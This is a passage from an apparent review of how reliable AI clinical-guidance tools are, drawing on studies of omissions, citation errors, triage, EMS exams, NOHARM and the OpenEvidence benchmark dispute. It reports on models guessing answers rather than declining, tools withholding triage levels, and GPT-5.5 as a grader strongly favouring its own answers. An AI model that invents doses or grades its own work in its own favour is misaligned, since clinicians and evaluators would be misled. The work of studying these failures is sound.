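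A summarised answer can also weaken the advice in the guidance. In another of Bergamaschi and colleagues' scenarios, a long-term methamphetamine user arrived at a clinic with new seizures, severe high blood pressure and declining mental function. The guidance called for immediate transfer to an emergency department, but the model recommended an outpatient brain scan and neurology appointment. The tests were sensible, which could reassure a reader, but the delay could have been disastrous.

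Numbers can change because a model generates them the same way it generates the rest of the text. A value that appears often in its training data can replace a less common one in the passage. In the study of European heart guidelines, the errors that the checker missed were mostly small changes of this sort. An emergency doctor might question a dose that was ten times too high but would have no reason to question a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Software could compare every number in an answer with the numbers in the passages and highlight any that do not match, but it would miss a correct number attached to the wrong patient group.

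### Citations that do not support the claim

Readers can mistake a citation for proof that someone has checked the answer. *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that they need to know whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits their situation and what they plan to do. In the wrong catheter answer, the cited source exists and supports the claim for the three listed conditions, but it does not suit the situation because the recommendation does not cover a patient with a month of symptoms.

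Chatbots still give wrong or invented references fairly often. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) turned 70 recommendations from US bone and joint guidelines into questions. Five researchers each put all 70 questions to ChatGPT-5 and asked for references. Of the 2,736 references it gave, 7.1% were classed as fabricated, which included any missing from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Only 49.3% were correct in every detail, and 8% of the answers had a completely correct reference list.

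Many of the mistakes were minor, such as wrong page numbers for a paper that a reader could still find by its title. Others combined the titles of two similar studies. ChatGPT could search the web during the test, but the researchers did not record when it did so. A guideline tool can avoid most of these errors if its software attaches the link to each stored passage, so the model never has to write a reference.

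A model may cite a real source that does not support its claim. Bernstein and colleagues did not test for this, but Wu and colleagues did in 2025 with SourceCheckup, a method that compares the medical statements in a model's answer with the sources it cites. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that working links did not guarantee that the sources fully supported the answer, even when the model used retrieval. The problem continues in 2026 models. Most of the claims Claude Opus 5 made about US heart and diabetes guidelines went beyond the quotations attached to them.

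A cited source can fail to support a claim for several reasons. The model may write a sentence from memory and then attach the passage closest to it. It may combine two passages and cite only one. It may also put one link after a paragraph of five claims when the source supports only three. A reader who clicks the link will see a page about the right subject from a respected organisation, and may reasonably stop there. To detect the error, they have to look for a sentence that supports the claim, which takes much longer if the link opens a whole guideline instead of the relevant passage.

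### Guessing when there is no guidance

The last kind of failure occurs when the stored guidance does not answer the question. The safe reply is that the system found nothing, perhaps with advice on whom to call. A model may instead supply a plausible answer, such as a standard vasopressor dose where NICE leaves the dose to the hospital.

Models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, measures this with general factual questions, so its figures are not rates for clinical guidance. Its rate is the percentage of the questions a model failed to answer correctly that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and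 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These percentages are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, so 59% does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong 59% of the time. Suppose two models each answer 600 out of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 400, the first, with a guessing rate of 59%, would answer 236 wrongly and decline 164, while the second, with a rate of 4%, would answer 16 wrongly and decline 384. A clinician who acted on every answer would be misled about fifteen times as often by the first model.

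A similar calculation is possible for medicine using Guan and colleagues' questions about changed guidelines, though the models were older and the prompts contained no passages. Leaving aside invalid replies, GPT-4.1 never chose "I don't know", so it guessed on every question it could not answer correctly. GPT-5 guessed on 88% of such questions and GPT-4o on only 20%. GPT-4o was the least accurate of the three, with 45.0% of its answers correct compared with 71.1% for GPT-4.1. But it gave wrong answers, including outdated ones, only 9.3% of the time, compared with 19.9% for GPT-4.1.

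Whether a department should prefer a tool that refuses more often or one that guesses more often depends on what staff can do after a refusal. If they can call a pharmacist or a senior doctor, a refusal delays them by a few minutes, which is better than risking a wrong dose that could kill the patient. Frequent refusals would make the tool nearly useless to a crew with no phone signal and no one to ask, but a guessed dose would be just as dangerous there.

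Supplying passages and strict instructions should reduce guessing, but models still answered many questions that the passages did not support. Lewis and colleagues call for the NICE system to be tested, before anyone uses it with patients, on whether it declines to answer when it should. A guessed dose can look exactly like one taken from a guideline, with the same units and confident wording. The most useful clue would be a missing source, so the software could mark any sentence that has no cited passage. This check would miss an error if the model cited NICE's general advice on vasopressors for a dose that appears nowhere in it.

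## Applying guidance to a particular patient

Even a complete and accurate summary of the right guidance only describes what to do for a certain kind of patient, so someone still has to work out whether a particular patient fits that description.

Applying the NEXUS criteria, a rule for deciding whether an injured patient needs a neck scan, means checking the patient for five findings: tenderness along the midline of the neck, a neurological deficit such as a weak arm, reduced alertness, intoxication, or a painful injury elsewhere that could distract from neck pain. A doctor can skip the scan only if the patient has none of them.

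The clinician has to establish these facts by examining and questioning the patient, and then notice which ones are missing. If the notes don't mention tenderness, the neck may not be tender, or nobody may have pressed on it. The clinician then has to check all five conditions, because a single positive finding changes the answer. Finally, the clinician has to check what their grade permits. A local protocol might let a paramedic act on the result without calling a doctor, but require a less qualified colleague to call one.

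### Recognising a recommendation and following it

Models recognise many more recommendations than they follow. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and had a model write a conversation around each one. In one test, the models being tested read a conversation that applied the recommendation and had to identify it. In the other, they wrote the reply themselves, and a grading model judged whether it followed the recommendation.

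GPT-5 identified 79.5% of the recommendations and followed 63.2%. Llama 3 8B, a small model, identified almost as many (79.4%) but followed only 21.8%. Part of the gap between identifying and following recommendations arises because recognising advice is easier than producing it, and the models had no guideline text to work from. But GPT-5 followed nearly three times as many recommendations as Llama 3 8B despite identifying about the same share, so a test of knowledge is a poor guide to how a model will handle a patient.

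Giving a model the guideline narrows the gap but does not close it. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* (Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki, 2025) tested systems on 130 questions covering five clinically relevant points from each of 13 US neurology guidelines. For each point, one question asked for the knowledge directly and another described a hypothetical patient. Each system answered every question four times, and neurologists rated the answers.

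GPT-4o answered correctly 60% of the time from memory and 87% of the time when it could search the 13 guidelines. Its wrong answers fell from 12% to 4%, or 19 out of 520. Answers classed as wrong included potentially dangerous advice as well as answers that missed the question. A Llama model that searched the web instead got 67% right and 11% wrong.

With the guidelines, GPT-4o answered 92% of the knowledge questions correctly but only 82% of the case questions. The questions were paired by subject, so harder subjects can't explain the difference. The gap was smaller for most of the models without retrieval, which suggests that the search is part of the cause. Masanneck and colleagues propose that a description of a patient shares less wording with the guideline than a direct question does, so the search finds worse passages.

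Some errors were unrelated to the search. In a case about brain death, the patient in the question was breathing spontaneously, which rules out the diagnosis. One answer overlooked this and discussed an irrelevant breathing test.

Later tests on the same 130 questions had mixed results. Case questions were harder than knowledge questions for every version of Perplexity that Masanneck and colleagues tried, and also for OpenEvidence, though not significantly. Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, tested Prof. Valmed, a chatbot certified in Europe as a medical device. It answered 76.9% of case questions and 75.4% of knowledge questions correctly, so a tool does not have to be worse at cases. However, the questions had been public for some months by then, and the underlying model may have seen them in training.

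A model can also answer a single case correctly by luck. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which one model writes a case from a guideline passage and then two variants, each with one fact changed. The guideline still recommends the original action for one variant but a different action for the other. The model being tested answers all three cases separately and must name the deciding fact in each. It gets no credit for the right action with the wrong reason. A model that tends to drop conditions would probably fail this test, because its advice would stay the same when the deciding fact changed.

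### Ambulance exams and grades of staff

*Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering* (Ge, Murtaza and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do better when told a question's subject and the grade of staff the question is meant for. Its dataset, EMSQA, contains about 24,300 multiple-choice questions from practice tests for the US national ambulance exams, which have four levels: emergency medical responder, emergency medical technician (EMT), advanced EMT and paramedic.

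The system first uses a classifier to predict the question's level and its subject, such as trauma or airway care. It then searches about 40,000 sections of teaching material and 4 million patient records, keeps only results on the predicted subject, and adds up to 32 sections and 8 records to the prompt. The prompt also states the subject and level and asks the model to reason from them.

With Qwen3-4B, a small model, standard retrieval from the same material answered 78.1% of test questions from free websites and 75.5% of those from subscription sites correctly. When the researchers supplied the true subject and level, the best version reached 82.2% and 80.5%, an average gain of 4.59 percentage points. When it used the classifier's predictions instead, the gain was 3.44 points. The classifier identified the level correctly only about two-thirds of the time, but a hospital or ambulance service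 could avoid this error by taking the user's grade from their staff account.

These gains are weak evidence that a model will stay within the limits of a grade. The teaching material was not labelled by level, so the search could filter only by subject, and the level appeared only in the prompt.

Ge and colleagues also tested their models on a commercial simulation of the four exams, where the pass mark was 950. Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights, passed all four without retrieval or extra instructions, scoring 1,140 to 1,280. The system that added them scored 1,276 to 1,356 with its better search method, but took 75 to 99 minutes per exam. That is at least half a minute per question, a delay that a crew would notice. The 4-billion-weight models each failed at least one exam.

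Passing an exam shows that a model has much of the knowledge a candidate needs, but exam questions remove most of the work of applying it. EMSQA questions average about 14 words, supply the necessary facts and list the correct answer among the options. On a real call, the crew have to find the facts themselves, and some will be missing or contradictory. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji says that practising clinicians work out diagnoses from unstructured and incomplete data every day. Ge and colleagues also excluded questions with images or tables, so EMSQA does not test whether a model can read a heart tracing or a dosing chart.

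A national exam also does not cover local rules on which treatments each grade of responder may give. Suppose an EMT asks about a severe asthma attack in a county that reserves one of the drugs for paramedics. The EMT needs the steps an EMT may take and an instruction to call for a paramedic. An answer that gave the paramedic's dose could be medically correct and still lead the EMT to break the protocol. Software could remove the instructions for other grades before the search, as long as it kept the instruction to call for help. Testing this would require asking the same question as users of different grades and checking each answer against the local protocol.

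The models did worst on questions for emergency medical responders, the most basic grade. Ge and colleagues suggest that these questions are more about procedures and less like the medical text in training data. This poor performance is a concern because the least qualified staff may depend most on the tool.

### Sorting patients by urgency

Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is a common task in which staff apply one guideline to every patient. Rating a patient as less urgent than they are (under-triage) can delay vital treatment, while rating them as more urgent (over-triage) takes staff away from other patients.

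*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) tested a system on 236 real visits to a Hong Kong emergency department. DeepSeek-V3 summarises the triage nurse's note and selects up to two sections of Hong Kong's triage guideline. The software then finds similar cases among 3,000 past visits to the same hospital. The model makes one recommendation from the patient's immediate risk, one from the guideline and one from the past cases, and reconciles them into a final triage category.

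Senior nurses set the reference answers, seeing only the information available at triage. The researchers grouped the five categories into immediate, urgent and non-urgent. Over-triage fell from 28.8% of patients with the model alone to 12.7% when retrieval was added, a statistically significant improvement. Under-triage went from 1.7% to 1.3%, or from four patients to three, which could easily be chance.

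The model under-triaged different patients with and without retrieval. Without retrieval, it correctly classified all 46 patients who needed immediate care but rated four urgent patients non-urgent. With retrieval, it under-triaged three patients, all of whom needed immediate care but were rated urgent. At this hospital, urgent patients typically wait about 32 minutes and non-urgent patients about four hours, so either error could be dangerous. A department could not conclude from these numbers that retrieval makes triage safer for the sickest patients.

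The guideline alone worked best for the most critical category, where clear rules exist. Past cases helped most in the third and fourth of the five categories, where the guideline leaves more to judgement. But nobody had checked the categories that nurses gave those past cases at the time, so the system could repeat a department's habitual mistakes.

Wong and Wong also looked at what happened to the patients afterwards. Of the 130 who turned out to be critically ill or to need substantial treatment or admission, the system had placed 124 in the top three categories, compared with 122 for the model alone and 117 for the nurses on duty. It also placed 19 of the 96 low-risk patients in those categories, compared with 18 for the nurses. The study used old records from one hospital, so it does not show how nurses would respond to the system's advice. Each case took about a minute, which is acceptable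 for someone in a waiting room but too slow for someone who has collapsed.

Working through the guideline in order seems to matter more than the choice of model. Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, compared models' triage ratings with nurses' for 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department. Agreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.75 on a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Only a prompt that took the model through the triage algorithm step by step reached substantial agreement. Repeated runs also varied substantially in 23% of the cases tested, so the same patient could get a different priority on a second attempt.

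### When facts are missing

The facts in the question can matter as much as the guidance. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence 30 clinical scenarios, each written once with symptoms alone and once with objective clinical data added. They also varied details such as the patient's demographics, and collected 960 responses in total.

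OpenEvidence under-triaged 25% of emergencies when given symptoms alone and none when objective data were added. The data also reduced over-triage of patients who could safely have stayed at home, from 78.7% to 57.8%. The improvement in under-triage is unlikely to be chance, but there were too few scenarios to show that the tool never misses an emergency. The scenarios came from an earlier test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in which a chatbot for the public under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies.

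In 65 responses, OpenEvidence gave no triage level. This can be the right response when facts are missing, but all 65 concerned patients who needed only routine care or could stay at home. It always gave a level for emergencies described by symptoms alone, and it under-triaged one in four of them. A clinician therefore can't take a confident answer as a sign that the tool had enough information. A better design would prompt the clinician for the missing blood pressure or oxygen level before giving a triage level.

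New facts can also make a prediction worse. In the ambulance study by Gunawardena and colleagues, the software updated its choice of protocol five times as information arrived. Accuracy rose overall, but each update replaced a correct first choice with a wrong one in 2.5% to 5.7% of cases. In the development data, the correct protocol usually stayed in the top three, so a tool that keeps showing several candidates would lose it less often.

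### Running a rule as code

If a recommendation is a strict rule, ordinary software can apply it more reliably than a language model. *CDR-Agent* (Xiang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a model only to read the patient's notes. The system contains 15 published clinical decision rules for injuries, including NEXUS. Each rule combines a patient's findings into a decision, and the researchers wrote each one as a short Python program.

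CDR-Agent chooses rules by comparing an embedding of the clinical note with an embedding of each rule's description. It fits a bell curve to the 15 similarity scores and selects any rule whose score is unusually high. Some notes match no rule, so if no score stands out, it selects nothing. GPT-4o then extracts the facts the rule needs from the note, and the software discards rules that exclude the patient, such as a children's rule for an adult. Finally, the software calculates the decision.

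The researchers compared this with giving GPT-4o the note and all the rules at once. They tested both methods on 400 synthetic notes, which a model wrote from real children's records, and 144 notes from public datasets, which they describe as real-world. In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients with a positive outcome for whom the rule recommended a scan, and specificity is the share of other patients for whom it did not recommend one.

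| Measure | Synthetic notes, GPT-4o alone → CDR-Agent | Real-world notes, GPT-4o alone → CDR-Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose exactly the right rules | 42.0% → 98.3% | 42.6% → 51.3% |
| Sensitivity | 81.8% → 98.3% | 93.6% → 68.3% |
| Specificity | 70.8% → 68.7% | 65.2% → 98.3% |
| Average time | 4.1 s → 1.2 s | 8.7 s → 1.2 s |

CDR-Agent did very well on the synthetic notes, which were short, had no missing facts and each matched exactly one rule. On the real-world notes, it chose exactly the right rules only about half the time, and its sensitivity was much lower than GPT-4o's. The sensitivity figures cover only the rules it had chosen correctly. A positive outcome in the synthetic notes meant a diagnosed injury. The real-world notes did not record this reliably, so the researchers instead counted whether the patient had received a scan, as inferred by GPT-4o, and some of those scans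 may have been unnecessary.

Facts missing from the notes probably explain much of the low sensitivity. When a note does not mention a finding, CDR-Agent's code records it as absent. For NEXUS, a note that mentions none of the five findings produces "Imaging not necessary", even if nobody has examined the patient's neck. The cautious choice with a possible broken neck is to scan, although Xiang and colleagues call the system's behaviour on these notes conservative. They chose to record unmentioned findings as absent for automated testing and expect clinicians to supply missing facts in practice.

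The code could instead record each finding as present, absent or unknown. If any of the five is present, NEXUS recommends a scan whatever the others are. If all five are absent, the patient does not need one. If none is present but at least one is unknown, the program should prompt the user for any unknown value before giving a decision. A language model could still misread the note, so the screen should show the value it extracted for each finding.

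Most guidance is not available as code, and coding it by hand is slow. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to translate sections of NICE's cancer guidance into logical rules. One recommendation is to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 and over with weight loss and any of seven other problems, such as back pain or new diabetes. The rule checks the patient's age, then weight loss, then whether at least one of the seven other problems is present.

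Clinicians found few invented details in the rules, but many rules left something out, such as the word "urgent". The model also did not capture the order of steps in a recommendation to scan before draining the bile duct. Losing either kind of detail could be dangerous in an emergency protocol. The translation was only 54.8% accurate for the lung cancer guideline, which has more varied wording.

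The researchers then ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 patient descriptions. The system missed 23% of the recommendations that applied, and on average 11% of those it produced did not apply. Most of these errors came from patient facts the model missed or added when reading the descriptions, not from the rules. An expert can correct a rule once for each edition of a guideline, but a clinician has to confirm the facts for every patient.

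## How deployed tools are tested and why results conflict

A hospital choosing a tool has to rely largely on published tests, because a tool's design alone does not show how often its answers will be wrong. In 2026, those tests disagreed on whether medical search tools such as OpenEvidence give doctors better answers than general chatbots. The results depend heavily on who scores the answers and what they count as a mistake.

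### Three ways to score an answer

The cheapest grader is another language model, but its rankings may not match doctors'. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had practising physicians compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, then had the three general models grade the same pairs. The models' rankings generally matched the physicians' on which system was best, but not on the order of the others.

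Feng and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three models into a jury gave −0.07, about what a random order would give. These figures are rough, because with only four systems to rank, swapping two neighbours changes tau by 0.33. Even so, they give little support for letting models decide which tool a hospital should buy.

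Clinicians know what a doctor needs from an answer, but they often disagree with each other. When two physicians in this study rated the same pair of answers, their agreement (weighted kappa) was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five qualities, and 0.09 for the fifth, how easy an answer was to verify. The median physician took 127 seconds to read two answers and rate all five qualities, which leaves little time to look for an omission. Length also affected the accuracy ratings. All three general models won more comparisons than they lost when their answer was the longer one, and lost more than they won when it was shorter. A test like this could penalise the brief answers that suit an emergency.

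Simple scoring schemes also give serious and trivial flaws the same weight. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), specialists scored summaries out of ten and took off one point for each flaw. A summary would lose one point for completeness whether it left out a vital warning or a minor concept. The specialists also commented that they valued details the scores did not capture, such as drug doses.

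Researchers can instead weight each mistake by the harm it could do. This separates serious omissions from trivial ones, but someone first has to list the actions that matter in each case and judge how much harm each error could cause. The score leaves out any mistake the list doesn't cover, and it doesn't measure how quickly a clinician could read the answer or check its sources.

### How NOHARM weights harm

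The largest test of this kind is NOHARM, which Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced in *First, do NOHARM*. A later version of the paper reports tests run in 2026. The group, led from Stanford and Harvard, is different from the one behind SourceCheckup. The researchers chose 100 cases across ten specialties from written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and changed details to protect patients' identities. They also made ten variants of each case with changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history.

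Eight language models then suggested good and bad actions for each case. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic at a stated dose. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Physicians' judgement | Harmful error | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | Should be recommended | Severe, if left out | 24 |
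| 8 | Should be recommended | Moderate, if left out | 8 |
| 7 | Should be recommended | Mild, if left out | 1 |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | None | 1/3 |
| 3 | Should not be recommended | Mild, if included | 1 |
| 2 | Should not be recommended | Moderate, if included | 8 |
| 1 | Should not be recommended | Severe, if included | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Otherwise it drops to moderate.

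A grading model scores a plan by extracting its recommended actions and matching them to the list. Weighted recall is the share of the total weight of appropriate actions that the plan covers. Suppose a case has one appropriate action rated 9, with a weight of 24, one rated 8, with a weight of 8, and four rated 7, with a weight of 1 each. The total weight is 36. A plan that omits only the action rated 9 has a recall of 12/36, or 33%, even though it covers five of the six actions. Omitting only one of the actions rated 7 gives a recall of 35/36, or 97%. Weighted precision falls when the plan includes actions that the physicians rated inappropriate. The overall score is the harmonic mean (F1) of weighted recall and weighted precision. A partly correct action, such as the right drug at a different dose, gets half credit.

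Wu and colleagues tried many sets of weights and chose this one because similar sets ranked the models in nearly the same order. The weights do not mean that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

The grading model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (average kappa 0.80 versus 0.78). It did much better than the model judges in Feng and colleagues' study, probably because the physicians had already decided which actions mattered and the model only had to find them in the text. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes having a jury of models score harm as well, because physicians cannot annotate answers on a large scale. The jury in Feng and colleagues' study matched the physicians poorly, so developers would need to check such a system against physicians' ratings before using it.

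### What NOHARM found

Wu and colleagues tested 45 language models and four clinical tools that retrieve documents, but focused on the tools and 20 of the more recent models. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and most of the unsafe answers in the NICE test had also left something out.

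Some of the errors were dangerous recommendations. One patient with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction, with unstable blood pressure, to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and urgently referring the patient to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent a reaction.

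The researchers also scored a plan of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. That figure is relevant to a department with no specialist to call, because a tool that leaves something out may still be better than no advice. But most emergency doctors already have protocols and colleagues, so doing nothing is a weak comparison for them.

The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error, and Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among them. Companies still used the study to promote their own products. Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, announced that Doximity's tool had won, while AMBOSS reported that its own tool performed best.

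How a user asks the question also affects the scores. Prompting for complete recommendations raised the general models' scores but lowered those of the clinical tools, which probably have such instructions built in. The clinical tools stayed ahead as a group with every prompt. Irrelevant changes to a case lowered every system's scores, though the clinical tools' scores fell less. When the researchers typed a subset of the cases into the products by hand, the scores were lower than when software sent the questions directly. The two rounds took place at slightly different times, so updates may explain part of the gap, but a hospital should not assume that its staff will get the published scores.

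These error rates do not apply to emergencies. The cases were puzzling but mostly not urgent, and many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. The grader was also strict, often counting an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it. In an ambulance, there would be less counselling and follow-up to omit, but also less time to correct a serious omission.

### The dispute over specialised tools

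In a study published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026, Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health found that three general models outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a tool from the publisher of a widely used medical reference work. Within weeks, Feng and colleagues reported that OpenEvidence outperformed general models on their Real-POCQi test ("real-world point-of-care queries").

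General models scored much higher than medical tools in the NYU study. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on exam questions, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI published with scoring rubrics, GPT-5.2 scored 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%. The general models also did better on 100 questions based on ones that physicians had asked.

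Feng and colleagues reported win differences, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7 percentage points and GPT-5.5 had −21.1. When physicians compared the two directly, they rated OpenEvidence more accurate in 45.0% of comparisons, GPT-5.5 more accurate in 14.7%, and the two about equal in the rest.

| | NYU Langone study | Real-POCQi |
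| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Exam questions, HealthBench and 100 real questions from an organisation's ChatGPT system | 620 real questions from OpenEvidence, plus 187 from HealthBench |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Judges | Three models for the public tests, 12 physicians for the real questions | 149 physicians, matched to questions by specialty |
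| Scoring | Each answer on its own | Two answers side by side |
| Interests | OpenEvidence alleges an undisclosed conflict, but Oermann stands by the disclosures | OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians |

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence called for the NYU paper to be retracted. The company alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and published the study after being refused. Oermann replied that the researchers had disclosed their interests as the journal and institution required. The Real-POCQi researchers have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, and one of them analysed the results without knowing which system was which. But the company's role in collecting the data is a good reason to repeat the study independently.

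Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies and finished ahead of OpenEvidence in one and behind it in the other, so newer versions of the general models cannot explain the reversal. OpenEvidence itself may have improved. It has no public version numbers, so Feng and colleagues could identify the version they tested only by date, 15 June 2026.

The use of models as judges does not fully explain the conflicting results either. In the NYU study, physicians also preferred the general models on the real questions. In the other study, the model judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best.

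The source of the questions probably matters more. Each study took its real questions from a product on one side of the dispute, and doctors may ask different products different kinds of question. Adam Rodman, a physician who also worked on NOHARM, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. If other doctors do the same, each set of questions would favour the product it came from. A similar doubt applies to Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), a company report on 1,315 comparisons that favoured Doximity's own tool.

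But the choice of questions cannot fully explain the conflict, because OpenEvidence also came out ahead on HealthBench when physicians in Feng and colleagues' study judged the answers, with a win difference of 14.1 points for accuracy. In the NYU study, it had scored about 25 percentage points below GPT-5.2 on other HealthBench questions. The scoring method therefore seems to have had a large effect. Under a rubric, an answer earns points for including what the rubric's writers expected, while in a side-by-side comparison a specialist decides what matters. General models may also have an advantage on public tests because their training data may include the answers, as peer reviewers of the NYU study objected.

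Both samples of physicians have weaknesses. The 12 in the NYU study came from one institution, and Feng and colleagues found no sign that the researchers had matched them to questions by specialty. For Real-POCQi, OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of those 149 had OpenEvidence accounts. The company's tool also won among those without accounts, but by a smaller margin, so familiarity with it does not fully explain the result.

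The Real-POCQi results are harder to interpret because physicians in the main analysis rated the quality of sources without seeing citations. OpenEvidence had its largest lead in that analysis, 38.8 points, on this measure, but the physicians could judge only by sources named in the text and by how authoritative it sounded. Its lead for accuracy was 35.7 points among physicians who saw the citations, compared with 24.7 among those who did not. The citations may have helped physicians confirm what was correct, or may have just made the answers more convincing.

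Neither study settles which kind of tool is better for emergencies. NOHARM is some evidence for specialised tools, because it scored actions instead of overall impressions and still put them ahead. But a win difference is of little use to a department deciding whether a tool is safe, because one answer in a pair can win even if both leave out the same warning.

### Real references and supported claims

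Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 150 standard prompts into OpenEvidence and checked whether all 4,979 references in its answers exist (*Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*). They confirmed none as fabricated but found attribution errors in three abstracts. In a much smaller test, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers verified all 47 of OpenEvidence's references. By comparison, Bernstein and colleagues classed 7.1% of ChatGPT-5's references as fabricated, though they asked different questions.

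OpenEvidence therefore seems to have largely solved the problem of invented references, as expected of a tool that retrieves documents before it answers. But Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported the claims they were cited for, which a doctor about to give a drug needs to know. The answers averaged 33 references each, far too many for anyone to check during an emergency.

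*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found only eleven peer-reviewed studies of OpenEvidence up to January 2026. OpenEvidence was the main subject of eight and a comparator in the other three. The tool did best on structured questions based on guidelines and less consistently on complex cases, and it sometimes misinterpreted a source it had cited correctly. The reviewers considered this evidence thin for a tool in such wide daily use and called for studies that track patients' outcomes. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves those outcomes.

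### What a test with no errors can rule out

Small tests can also make a tool look safer than it is. Ive and colleagues found no major omissions in 96 answers when the model selected guideline lines by number. If the true rate of major omissions is p and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing none in n answers is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper 95% limit is the major omission rate, p, at which the chance of finding no major omissions falls to 5%. For 96 answers, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/96), or 3.1%. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of answers, gives the same figure. A department that asked such a tool 100 questions a day could therefore see about three major omissions a day without contradicting the study. The true rate may be far lower, but 96 answers are too few to establish that.

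Clinicians rated none of the NICE system's 70 answers from either model completely wrong, which by the same calculation is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.2%.

To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, a test needs enough error-free answers for 0.999ⁿ to fall to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The approximation gives 3,000. If reviewers found a single error, they would need about 4,740 answers to support the same limit.

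Few research teams could obtain that many expert ratings. The ten headache specialists in Lozano and colleagues' study spent more than 120 hours on 200 ratings, or about 36 minutes each. At that pace, rating 2,995 answers would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Checking only for major omissions would be faster, but a reviewer would still have to compare each answer with the whole guideline.

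Researchers cannot avoid this work by asking variations of the same question, because a model that fails on one version will often fail on the others. NOHARM has 1,100 items, but they come from 100 cases with 11 versions each, and results for versions of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. With m versions per case and a correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent items is

1,100 / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

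This gives between 116 and 183. NOHARM's 100 cases are enough to compare systems well, but they cannot rule out a rare failure the way a test with 1,100 unrelated patients could.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 would also hold only for questions like those in the test, and only if the reviewers noticed every error. The clinicians in Ive and colleagues' study often disagreed about completeness, so some omissions could have gone uncounted. An update to the model, the search or the documents could change the error rate. If the tool changes without a version number, a hospital might not know when to repeat the test.

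## What clinicians do with the answers

The harm from a wrong answer depends on what the clinician does next. A doctor who notices that a warning is missing loses a little time, but one who does not may give the wrong treatment. A correct answer helps only if someone opens the tool, reads the answer and acts on it. Researchers have studied what clinicians do with wrong answers mainly by using written cases. They have studied the use of mostly correct answers in clinics and an emergency department.

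### Physicians given wrong advice

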